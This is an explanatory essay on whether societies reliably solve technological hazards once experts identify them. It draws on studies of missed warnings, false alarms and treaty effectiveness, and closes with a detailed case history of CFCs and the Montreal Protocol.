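# Do societies reliably solve technology problems once they are identified?

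## What is meant by saying that society solves the problems it sees?

New technologies often harm people in ways nobody intended. Lead in petrol damaged children's brains, asbestos gave cancer to people who worked with it, and the gases in old refrigerators thinned the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In each case scientists eventually identified the danger and told people who could act on it. Many people expect that once a society sees a problem, it will put money and talent into the problem and eventually solve it. Historians, economists and forecasters disagree about how far this is true, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as seeing or solving a problem.

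People commonly expect that recognizing a hazard reliably leads to enough mitigation. Here, a hazard is recognized once credible experts have identified it and said so where decision-makers could hear them. Mitigation is action that reduces the chance or size of the harm, so learning or talking about the harm does not count.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

The boldest version of this claim comes from Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist. In an interview for *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, an article on the forum LessWrong, he called it his law of slow-moving disasters: "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". On his blog he gave the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun the food supply, but farming improved. He also wrote that he grew up among people who expected a nuclear war,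 which never came, and that people expected oil to run out, but drillers kept finding more.

Commenters on the philosopher Stefan Schubert's essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) questioned this list. One noted that Malthus had described what would happen if population grew without limit, which it did not. And the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union fell apart, which surprised nearly everyone, so it is an odd example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Readers of the *Review* offered tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade as counterexamples, then disagreed about what "fixed" meant. One thought that the United States had dealt with smoking, because fewer Americans were dying of it and most smokers knew the risks. Another replied that worldwide deaths were still climbing decades after doctors had established the danger, and that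 nobody should call a problem fixed while it is getting worse. That seems a sensible minimum. The condition "plenty of advance notice" also lets a defender of the law say, after any disaster, that the notice was too short.

Schubert makes a weaker claim, which is harder to refute. He thinks that people who predict the future tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming, and he calls this error sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's forecast that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and the fear of mass computer failures at the turn of the year 2000 (Y2K). When a reader brought up Adams's law, Schubert distinguished his claim from it. He wrote that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and that the bias is one reason to discount gloomy forecasts, though other reasons may outweigh it. Another reader listed such disasters,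 including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert asked whether observers at the time had wrongly expected the actors to wake up to the danger, since his claim is about the average error in forecasts.

The claim is about an average, though, and he supports it with a handful of examples. Testing it properly would require a fair sample of old forecasts and their outcomes, which, as one of his readers remarked, is hard to put together.

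### Warnings, predictions and forecasts that undo themselves

Schubert suggests two causes for the bias. The first is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out how people will react to it. The second is that people confuse warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts, with predictions, which take people's actions into account. Someone who says "the harbour will flood by 2060" may mean either. If she meant a warning and listeners take it for a prediction, she will look too pessimistic once the town has built a sea wall.

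She may also have a motive for leaving it vague. Schubert argues that a warning about what would happen if nobody acted does not frighten people much, because everyone knows that somebody will do something. A flat prediction of disaster does frighten them, and if it frightens them into acting, the disaster becomes less likely and the prediction turns out false, perhaps as she hoped.

Suppose, as a simple model, that when forecasters announce a probability of disaster p, people respond and the true probability becomes 0.7 − 0.75p. If the forecasters announce 80%, people respond strongly and the true risk drops to 10%. If they announce 20%, few people respond and the true risk is 55%. The response makes both forecasts wrong, but an announcement of 40% produces a true risk of exactly 40%. A reader of the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that an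 accurate forecast like this must exist whenever the response varies smoothly with the forecast. It may not exist when the response jumps. If governments do nothing when the announced risk is below 50% and everything they can otherwise, the true risk is either 70% or 10%, and no forecast can be accurate. Even in the smooth case, announcing 80% is more useful for averting the disaster than announcing the accurate 40%, because it lowers the true risk to 10%.

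*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving two numbers, the chance of disaster if society does not respond and the chance if it responds in some stated way. The first serves as a warning, and heeding it does not make either estimate wrong.

Self-defeating forecasts also make history hard to interpret. A missed warning is a real hazard that people failed to act on in time despite early evidence. A false alarm is a hazard that people acted on but that turned out not to be real or serious. Years later, a successful mitigation looks much like a false alarm, because in both cases the disaster did not happen. Telling them apart requires estimating what would have happened without the effort.

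The same difficulty affects estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because every estimate includes a guess about how hard people will work to prevent the catastrophe. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes part of the wide disagreement over the dangers of AI to forecasters assuming different amounts of safety spending and regulation without saying so.

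### Why optimists expect solutions

The economist Julian Simon argued in *Resources and Population* (Simon, 1996) that growing population and income push up the price of a natural resource, which sends people looking for new supplies. In his account, most of them fail, but a few find new sources or substitutes, and people end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. Simon had bet on this view in 1980 against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, using a basket of five metals, $200 worth of each. According to the Hoover Institution, Ehrlich's side would pay the difference if the basket was worth less than $1,000 after ten years, and Simon would pay if it was worth more. It was worth less, and Ehrlich paid.

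This mechanism depends on a price, however. A copper shortage costs copper users money and enriches whoever relieves it. Exhaust fumes are an externality, meaning that the harm falls on people other than the driver who makes them, so no rising price gives anyone a reason to look for a cure. Simon's evidence is therefore good for resource shortages but much weaker for pollution. When the physicist Bob Park asked whether doomsayers might have helped bring about the cleaner environment Simon often cited, Simon answered that people who warn of real trouble do help, but that he knew of no evidence that false warnings do good on balance.

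In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that problems are inevitable but soluble, because people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, given the right knowledge. This is a claim about what is possible, and it leaves open whether anyone will find the knowledge in time or use it.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, calls his position solutionism. In a short statement on his blog, The Roots of Progress, he distinguishes it from the views of optimists who play problems down and pessimists who doubt that solutions exist. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he urges people to investigate at the first hint of trouble. He also counts more than gadgets as solutions, since roads became safer through driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving as well as seat belts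 and air bags. One of his best examples is electrical fires. In the early 1890s American fire insurers traced heavy losses to bad wiring and badly made appliances. They paid for a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories, which by 1923 was labelling more than half a billion items a year. The insurers were also the ones paying for the fires, and I would guess this matters more than his account suggests.

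Solutionism is advice, not a forecast that people will take it. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher Danaher draws roughly this distinction between optimists who hold that good outcomes are certain or very likely and those who hold only that they are possible if people work for them. Adams's law belongs with the first, stronger kind of optimism. Danaher concludes that the strong forms are not defensible, but that a modest form based on human effort may be.

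### Why sceptics doubt it

Schubert himself lists conditions under which he would expect sleepwalking. The catastrophe may come too fast for anyone to react, or people may be unsure that it is coming. Voters may see it coming and still care more about this month's bills. Conflict may get in the way, and so may free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. He gives climate change as an example of free riding. The problem may also be technically harder than it first looked. He adds that people probably don't tell these situations apart well enough, so they underrate the danger in some cases and overrate it in more. He also doesn't want the bias to become an excuse for relaxing: "If pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions."

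Adams counts slowness as an advantage because it gives people time. A Wilson Center report on slow-moving threats takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that people seldom act on such problems even after noticing them, because human brains evolved to respond to sudden dangers. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the claim that people seldom act does not depend on it. *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* (Olson and Rejeski, 2018) classifies most environmental problems as slow threats, in which small, barely noticeable changes add up to large damage.

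The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon accepts much of Simon's mechanism but examines where it fails. *The Ingenuity Gap* (Homer-Dixon, 1995) defines ingenuity as ideas that people apply to practical social and technical problems. A society facing scarcity needs a minimum amount of ingenuity to stay as well off as before, and it has an ingenuity gap when its supply stays below that minimum for long. Scarcity raises the minimum. As Simon said, it can also raise the supply through prices, but market failure, social friction, lack of capital, and the limits of science hold the supply back. Homer-Dixon also separates generating a solution from delivering it, and he thinks that social ingenuity, which builds working markets, research bodies and governments, has to come before technical ingenuity. He was writing about poor countries and natural resources, and he acknowledged that he had no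 way to measure ingenuity. But the distinction between generating and delivering solutions also applies to technological hazards.

The geographer Diamond (2003), in *WHY DO SOME SOCIETIES MAKE DISASTROUS DECISIONS?*, sorts the failures into four kinds.

- A group may not anticipate the problem. Norwegian settlers in Iceland cleared the forests as they would have done on Norway's heavy clay, and the light volcanic soil blew away.
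- It may not perceive a problem that has arrived, often because a slow trend hides inside large yearly swings.
- It may perceive the problem and not try to solve it.
- It may try and fail, as Montana did with a weed whose roots go down twenty feet.

Diamond suspects that the most common of these failures is not trying to solve the problem, and this failure counts most against the optimists. He explains that a few people make large, certain and immediate profits from leaving things as they are, while the losses are small for each of the many who bear them. After Montana passed a law in 1971 requiring mining companies to clean up after themselves, some of them extracted the ore and then declared bankruptcy. The Dutch, by contrast, spend heavily on dikes. A Dutch colleague told Diamond that they do so because rich and poor live on the same low land and would drown together if the dikes failed.

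Diamond's most famous example has not held up well. He opened with Easter Island, whose people, he said, felled every tree and then lost nine in ten of their number in a collapse. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) reports on the genomes of fifteen islanders from past centuries and rules out a severe population crash in the 1600s. This doesn't settle whether the islanders felled the trees, but the collapse that supposedly followed now looks doubtful. Diamond also did not think that societies usually fail. He ended with some that foresaw deforestation and managed their forests well, including eighteenth-century Japan.

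### From a warning to a lasting result

"Solving a problem" runs together several things that can come apart. It helps to separate eight steps.

1. Warning: experts identify the hazard and tell people who could act on it.
2. Acceptance: the people with the power to act stop disputing that the hazard is real.
3. Attention: the problem wins a place on the agenda, often after a focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster.
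4. Money: somebody pays for the work, or a law obliges somebody to.
5. A working technique: there is a way to reduce the harm at a bearable cost.
6. Adoption: the people who cause the harm actually use it.
7. A measured fall in harm: fewer people get ill or die than would have done otherwise.
8. A fall that lasts after attention has moved elsewhere.

The order is not strict. In Crawford's history of smog, a medical journal warned about car exhaust in 1923, and in 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned combustible gases into carbon dioxide and water. So a crude technique existed before much money was available. Catalytic converters became standard on new American cars only by 1975, after clean-air laws had forced carmakers into a large research programme. Sceptics of technical fixes have this sort of delay in mind. Stanford Social Innovation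 Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes a "horizon bias", the habit of assuming that whatever people can imagine doing with technology is nearly within reach.

Efforts to solve a problem can stall early. Suppose a sealant on flat roofs gives off a vapour that slowly damages the kidneys of the people living underneath. A university team finds the link and tells the health ministry. The ministry's scientists repeat the work and agree, and the manufacturers reluctantly accept the finding too. Newspapers cover it for a month, and parliament holds a hearing. Then health officials say that roofs are the housing ministry's responsibility, and housing officials say that landlords should pay. A new roof costs a landlord £9,000 and protects only the tenants, so landlords wait to see whether they will get a subsidy. Three years later, no one disputes the danger, but the sealant is still on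 the roofs.

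## What do studies of many cases show?

Individual cases can be found to support either side of this argument, so some researchers have collected many of them. The European Environment Agency compiled cases of ignored warnings, two of its contributors checked a long list of supposed false alarms, and a team in Canada pooled studies of whether international treaties achieve their aims. These collections give some evidence of how often societies respond well, but nobody has taken a fair sample of recognized hazards and counted how many ended well.

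### Warnings that people ignored

The best-known collection is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency, a European Union body, published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covers fourteen cases, including asbestos, radiation, overfishing and BSE ("mad cow disease"). Its preface dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898.

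The editors asked every author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it, what the action or delay cost, and what others could learn. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that the gap between warning and effective action was often years or decades and sometimes more than a century. In many cases adequate information existed well before regulators took decisive action, but it did not reach the right people, or they discounted it. The editors did not add up the costs. Most authors were technical experts, not economists, and the editors doubted that any single figure could be credible.

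BSE is an example of a delay early in the process. Scientists identified the disease in British cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking animals were entering the food chain. The government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of harm, although it had not looked for any.

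Nine chapters of the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) deal with missed warnings about health hazards, including leaded petrol, second-hand smoke, beryllium and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. According to its introduction, in all these cases there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action", and companies were slow and sometimes obstructive.

If several decades counts as plenty of notice, these cases contradict Scott Adams's law that any disaster seen well in advance gets fixed. They are much weaker evidence of how often societies fail, because the editors were looking for missed warnings. The European Environment Agency describes the project as an illustration of how damaging it can be to neglect the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a suspected hazard before the science is certain. For the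 second volume, the editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health.

Many authors had also been substantially involved in the subjects they wrote about. They knew the evidence well, but a scientist who has spent years warning about a chemical is not the ideal judge of whether the early warnings should have convinced everyone else. Outside experts reviewed the chapters, and the authors worked from a common set of questions, which reduces this problem somewhat.

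Hindsight is harder to deal with. The editors of the first volume told contributors to judge decisions in the "spirit of the times", as the news site edie reported in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. To do that for asbestos, we would want to know how many equally worrying reports people made in the 1890s about dusts and chemicals that turned out to be harmless, which we can't learn from a collection of missed warnings. If there were hundreds, ignoring the asbestos warning was more forgivable. Some of the verdicts are also still disputed. The 2013 introduction lists bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, among the missed warnings, but another chapter in the same book describes scientists still arguing over whether regulators have been too strict with it.

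Optimists claim only that people solve problems once they have seen them, so some of the harm in these volumes doesn't count against their claim. Before 1974 nobody had proposed a way for CFCs, the gases used in old refrigerators, to damage the ozone layer. The effects of the synthetic hormone DES on the children of women who took it were a complete surprise.

### Alarms that turned out to be false

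The editors of the first volume also looked for false alarms. They invited industry representatives to submit cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more thoroughly in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and two of them described that search again in the agency's second volume.

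That chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, drew on a list of 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles, several by critics of regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not there. On the scale they borrowed from climate science, high confidence starts at 67%. They looked first for reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then journal articles.

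Only four cases passed. A count of their full list gives this breakdown:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
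| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu was the most dramatic of the four. In early 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, but the government spent over $100 million on the campaign and probably about as much again on lawsuits and compensation. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was obviously wrong. As far as officials knew, no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and the one in 1957 had cost about $7 billion.

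Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism that caused cancer in rats does not operate in humans. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and insects, for years after concerns arose in the late 1960s. Later reviews found the food safe for consumers. The fourth case was Southern corn leaf blight, which ruined much of the US corn harvest in 1970. The US Department of Agriculture expected similar losses in 1971, so it had more corn planted. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

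Finding only four actual false alarms among 88 is striking, particularly since people who thought regulators overreacted had supplied much of the list. They had included acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming. This suggests, at least, that people who complain of false alarms are often wrong about which alarms were false.

It doesn't show that false alarms are rare, though, because the test for a false alarm is very hard to pass. Proving that something is harmless takes far more evidence than raising a suspicion. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. The test also leaves out alarms that the public acted on but regulators did not, such as the one over the MMR vaccine, which most people would call a harmful false alarm. Many British parents refused the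 vaccine after a small study suggested a link to autism, and large studies later found no link.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized the classification on different grounds, arguing that the original paper labelled many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Researchers using such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the paper found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that the number of false alarms would stay small.

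The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the cases are sorted. Among the cases with a verdict on the hazard itself, four were false alarms and 28 were real risks, so one in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half. The true share is presumably somewhere in that wide range.

Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. This goes beyond their evidence, because researchers picked the missed warnings by hand and found the alleged false alarms by searching for complaints. The number of cases in each group is therefore weak evidence of which error governments make more often.

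### Do treaties do what countries sign them to do?

Treaties offer a different test because countries that sign one have usually recognized a problem and stated what they want to do about it. Researchers can then check whether it happened. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues collected such checks for a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman says in his account for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 had enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically.

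*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* states its main finding in its title. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

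To compare effects on things as different as trade and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. If one treaty cuts a pollutant by 30%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and another cuts it by 2%, with a standard error of 1 point, both have a Z of 2, just above the 1.96 that researchers usually require before they call an effect statistically significant. The first treaty's effect is fifteen times as large, but the Z-statistics are the same because they measure how clearly a study detected an effect.

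More data also raises Z. Quadrupling the number of independent observations halves the standard error and doubles Z, even though the treaty works no better. Trade economists can compare thousands of pairs of countries, while someone studying torture has fewer than two hundred countries. This may explain some of the advantage of trade treaties, though probably not all of it.

For the same reason, failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", and a treaty that has been insufficiently studied may still have worked. The 224 studies also cover only the treaties that researchers chose to evaluate, out of more than 250,000.

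Studies must also estimate what would have happened without the treaty. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that both treaty ratifications and human rights scores tend to persist from year to year, and that ignoring this can make a treaty look effective when it isn't. Other biases can make a treaty look worse than it is. In the pooled results, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to be the most harmful treaty, associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. That could be so, but almost every country has ratified the convention, so there are hardly any countries outside it for comparison.

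The result on enforcement deserves more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards, because the team planned to compare treaties by policy area and enforcement before it had the results. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows this plan. Still, penalties are not assigned to treaties at random. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where countries want much the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests clash. If countries accept penalties mainly when they already want to cooperate, enforced treaties will look more effective partly because their problems were easier. Some scholars class ozone depletion, the subject of the Montreal Protocol, as benign, at least for the European Community.

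A problem can also still be solved when a treaty is weak, because countries can act on their own. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* distinguishes whether tobacco control policies work, as many have in individual countries, from whether adopting a treaty was a good way to reduce smoking. The pooled treaty results are evidence only about the effects of treaties.

More recent writing on environmental treaties is no more encouraging. After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater published a commentary in *Nature* about what they call "institutional paralysis". Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises their complaint that there are many meetings and decisions but very little effect on the world. But the commentary argues for reform and doesn't include a new count of successes and failures.

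### Why there is no success rate

It is hard to measure what share of recognized hazards societies solve, mainly because nobody has a complete list of them. A disaster that lasts for decades leaves victims, lawsuits and histories, but a hazard that an engineer notices and removes within a few months may leave only a line in a company's files.

Forgotten quick fixes can make societies look worse at solving problems than they are. Suppose historians remember 20 hazards. People solved six of them within 20 years of recognizing them, solved another six later, and never solved the other eight. The historians conclude that societies solve 30% of hazards quickly and 60% eventually. If people also solved ten other hazards quickly and everyone has forgotten them, the real figures are 53% (16 of 30) and 73% (22 of 30).

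Unfixed hazards can be forgotten too, because some harm people who have little power to keep them in the news. If the historians had also missed five hazards that experts identified and nobody ever fixed, the figures would fall back to 46% and 63%. The record is certainly incomplete, but nobody knows in which direction it is biased, or by how much. The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases of early action, but searching for successes wouldn't settle the matter either, because it selects cases by how they turned out, just as a search for missed warnings does.

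Studies can also misclassify successes, since a prevented disaster looks much like a false alarm. According to edie, *Late lessons* found no convincing false alarm, and Y2K was one of the candidates for later study. If the repairs did prevent widespread failures, counting Y2K as a false alarm would make society look more nervous and less competent than it was.

Even with a complete list, researchers would have to decide what counts as one hazard. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include second-hand smoke three times, for lung cancer, breast cancer and hearing problems, and each entry has a different verdict. Air pollution could be counted as one problem or fifty. The results also depend on when the cases are counted, because a hazard that experts recognized ten years ago can't yet have gone unsolved for 20 years, and a hazard listed as "never solved" has often just not been solved yet.

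A better study would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified, and assessed a generation later which warnings were true. The cases included asbestos, thalidomide and the sweetener cyclamate, according to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. Lawless's list favoured alarms that reached the news and left out dangers such as mining accidents. Mazur's aim was not to find out which problems people went on to solve, but someone could follow each true warning on a list like this forward and record whether and when the harm fell. That would give a success rate at least for hazards that made the news.

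A list of past cases cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face one hazard capable of killing everyone, and that half of them are wiped out. Historians on the 500 surviving planets would report that their society has overcome every such hazard so far. They would report the same if only ten planets had survived. A record of past survival is therefore very weak evidence about how well societies handle existential risks. Near misses and smaller disasters are more informative, because they leave survivors who can study what went wrong.

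## How was the ozone layer protected?

Most people who study the subject think the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, had a measurable effect, although Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues found none for environmental treaties as a group. Optimists often cite it as a success, and on the whole they are right. But countries took thirteen years after the first warning to agree on the treaty, and the version they signed in 1987 was too weak to protect the ozone layer.

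### The 1974 warning and the spray cans

General Motors and the chemical company DuPont introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to make refrigerators safer. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs don't burn, have very low toxicity and react with almost nothing. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

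In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where all this gas was going. Because CFCs react with so little, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. Over some years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine then takes part in two reactions:

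Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a loose oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone, and frees the chlorine atom to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound, so even a few parts per trillion of CFCs can matter.

Manufacturers objected that no measurements from the stratosphere supported the theory. But part of the problem was easy to fix. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and butane, hand pumps and roll-on sticks did the same job cheaply. Many Americans stopped buying the cans before any law required it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps around the same time. The European Community was more cautious, asking for a 30% cut in CFC use in aerosols and capping production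 capacity well above what its factories were making.

World production of CFCs dipped, and then the effort to limit them stalled. CFCs had no equally cheap replacement in their remaining uses, such as refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics, and those uses were growing. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The Reagan administration let a proposal to limit the other uses lapse, and DuPont wound down most of its search for replacements because nobody would pay more for a new gas unless the law made them. In 1984, CFCs would probably have looked like a problem that people had partly fixed and then abandoned.

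### The hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. No model had predicted this, because the models covered reactions between gases and left out the clouds that form in the polar stratosphere in winter. According to NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, a ring of wind called the polar vortex encloses very cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in this air, and chlorine and bromine can destroy ozone after interacting with the cloud particles. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but nobody had foreseen where the worst damage would occur or how fast.

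The dates cast some doubt on whether the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. Countries had signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, before the hole was reported, though it committed them only to research and cooperation, not to any cuts. When they negotiated cuts in 1986 and 1987, they left the hole out of the official scientific case because researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine or a change in the winds had caused it. Measurements from aircraft flown into the hole in August and September 1987 gave strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, but the results came out just after 24 countries and the European Community had signed the Protocol on 16 September. Still, the hole surely helped, since it was much easier to picture than a forecast of slow thinning.

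Some conditions already favoured an agreement before governments signed one. Fairly few chemical companies, mostly in rich countries, made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to regulate. Experience with spray cans had shown that at least one large use of CFCs could end without much trouble. In 1985 about 150 scientists produced a joint international assessment, so negotiators did not have to rely only on their own countries' experts.

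DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had also partly changed its position. In 1975 it had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. In September 1986 it publicly supported an international limit. In early March 1988, after the treaty, three US senators asked the company to keep its 1975 promise, but its chairman still refused. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

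DuPont may have supported the treaty because American producers had already lost the spray can market at home and did not want the next rules to apply only to them. This is more likely than the cynical explanation that the company had replacements ready and wanted a law that would force its customers to buy them, which doesn't fit the timing very well. DuPont had wound down its research around 1980, and it opened its first large plant for the main new refrigerant, HFC-134a, only after the treaty. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue, which must have made the decision easier.

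The substitutes that people credit with making the treaty possible were largely a result of it. In 1987, chemists knew which compounds to try, but nobody had built the factories or finished the toxicity tests. The treaty guaranteed buyers, and after that the work went quickly. Electronics firms had regarded one CFC as nearly irreplaceable for cleaning circuit boards, but within a few years many had switched to water, a solvent made from orange peel, or soldering methods that needed no cleaning.

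### Why half was not enough

The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. That sounds substantial, but CFCs stay in the air for so long that halving emissions would not have stopped the amount from rising. For a gas like this,

yearly change = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

In round numbers, the air in 1987 held 420 parts per trillion of CFC-12, the common refrigerant, which has a lifetime of about 100 years. Each year 4 parts per trillion broke down while emissions added 20, so the amount grew by 16. If emissions had been halved to 10, the amount would still have grown by 6 a year. Stopping the growth required cutting emissions by about 80%, and reducing the amount required a larger cut.

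The negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten, however. For chemicals already on its list, members can bring deadlines forward at a meeting, and the change binds everyone without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment. The main steps were these, with dates for rich countries (developing countries got longer):

| Meeting | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve the main CFCs by 1998 and freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers |
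| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000, and set up a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, and start limiting HCFCs, the first replacements |
| Montreal, 2007 | Bring forward the end of HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, the second replacements, by 85% by 2036 |

Regular scientific reviews informed these decisions. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer every four years. Other panels, which include many industry engineers, report on which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals could switch to substitutes and how soon. Hundreds of experts worked on the latest ozone assessment, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

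The treaty also dealt with free riding. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs cheaply and selling them to everyone else. The treaty therefore barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. These limits would have had little effect on outsiders if only a few countries had joined. Once nearly every producer was a member, a country outside had almost no one to trade CFCs with, and joining became cheaper than staying out. Trade limits are the kind of enforcement that stood out in the pooled treaty studies.

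Poorer countries had a different objection. They had used very few CFCs, and they didn't see why they should pay more for refrigerators to repair damage that others had done. The 1987 treaty gave them ten extra years, but China and India still stayed out. In London in 1990, the rich countries agreed to pay the extra cost of switching through a Multilateral Fund. For example, if a refrigerator factory had to spend $1.2 million on new equipment and a CFC line would have cost $800,000, it could ask for the $400,000 difference. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Expanding the Watch*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), describes how the fund works through the World Bank and three UN bodies. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

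### What the treaty achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but levels in the atmosphere fall much more slowly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reports that by 2022 atmospheric chlorine had fallen 11.5% from its 1993 peak and bromine 14.5% from its 1999 peak. Over Antarctica, levels of ozone-depleting substances have fallen about a third of the way to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, a NOAA scientist says in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

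The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of 2026. In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the layer to recover later this century. If Antarctic ozone recovers in 2066, full repair will have taken 92 years from the warning, although people did most of the work in the first 22 years.

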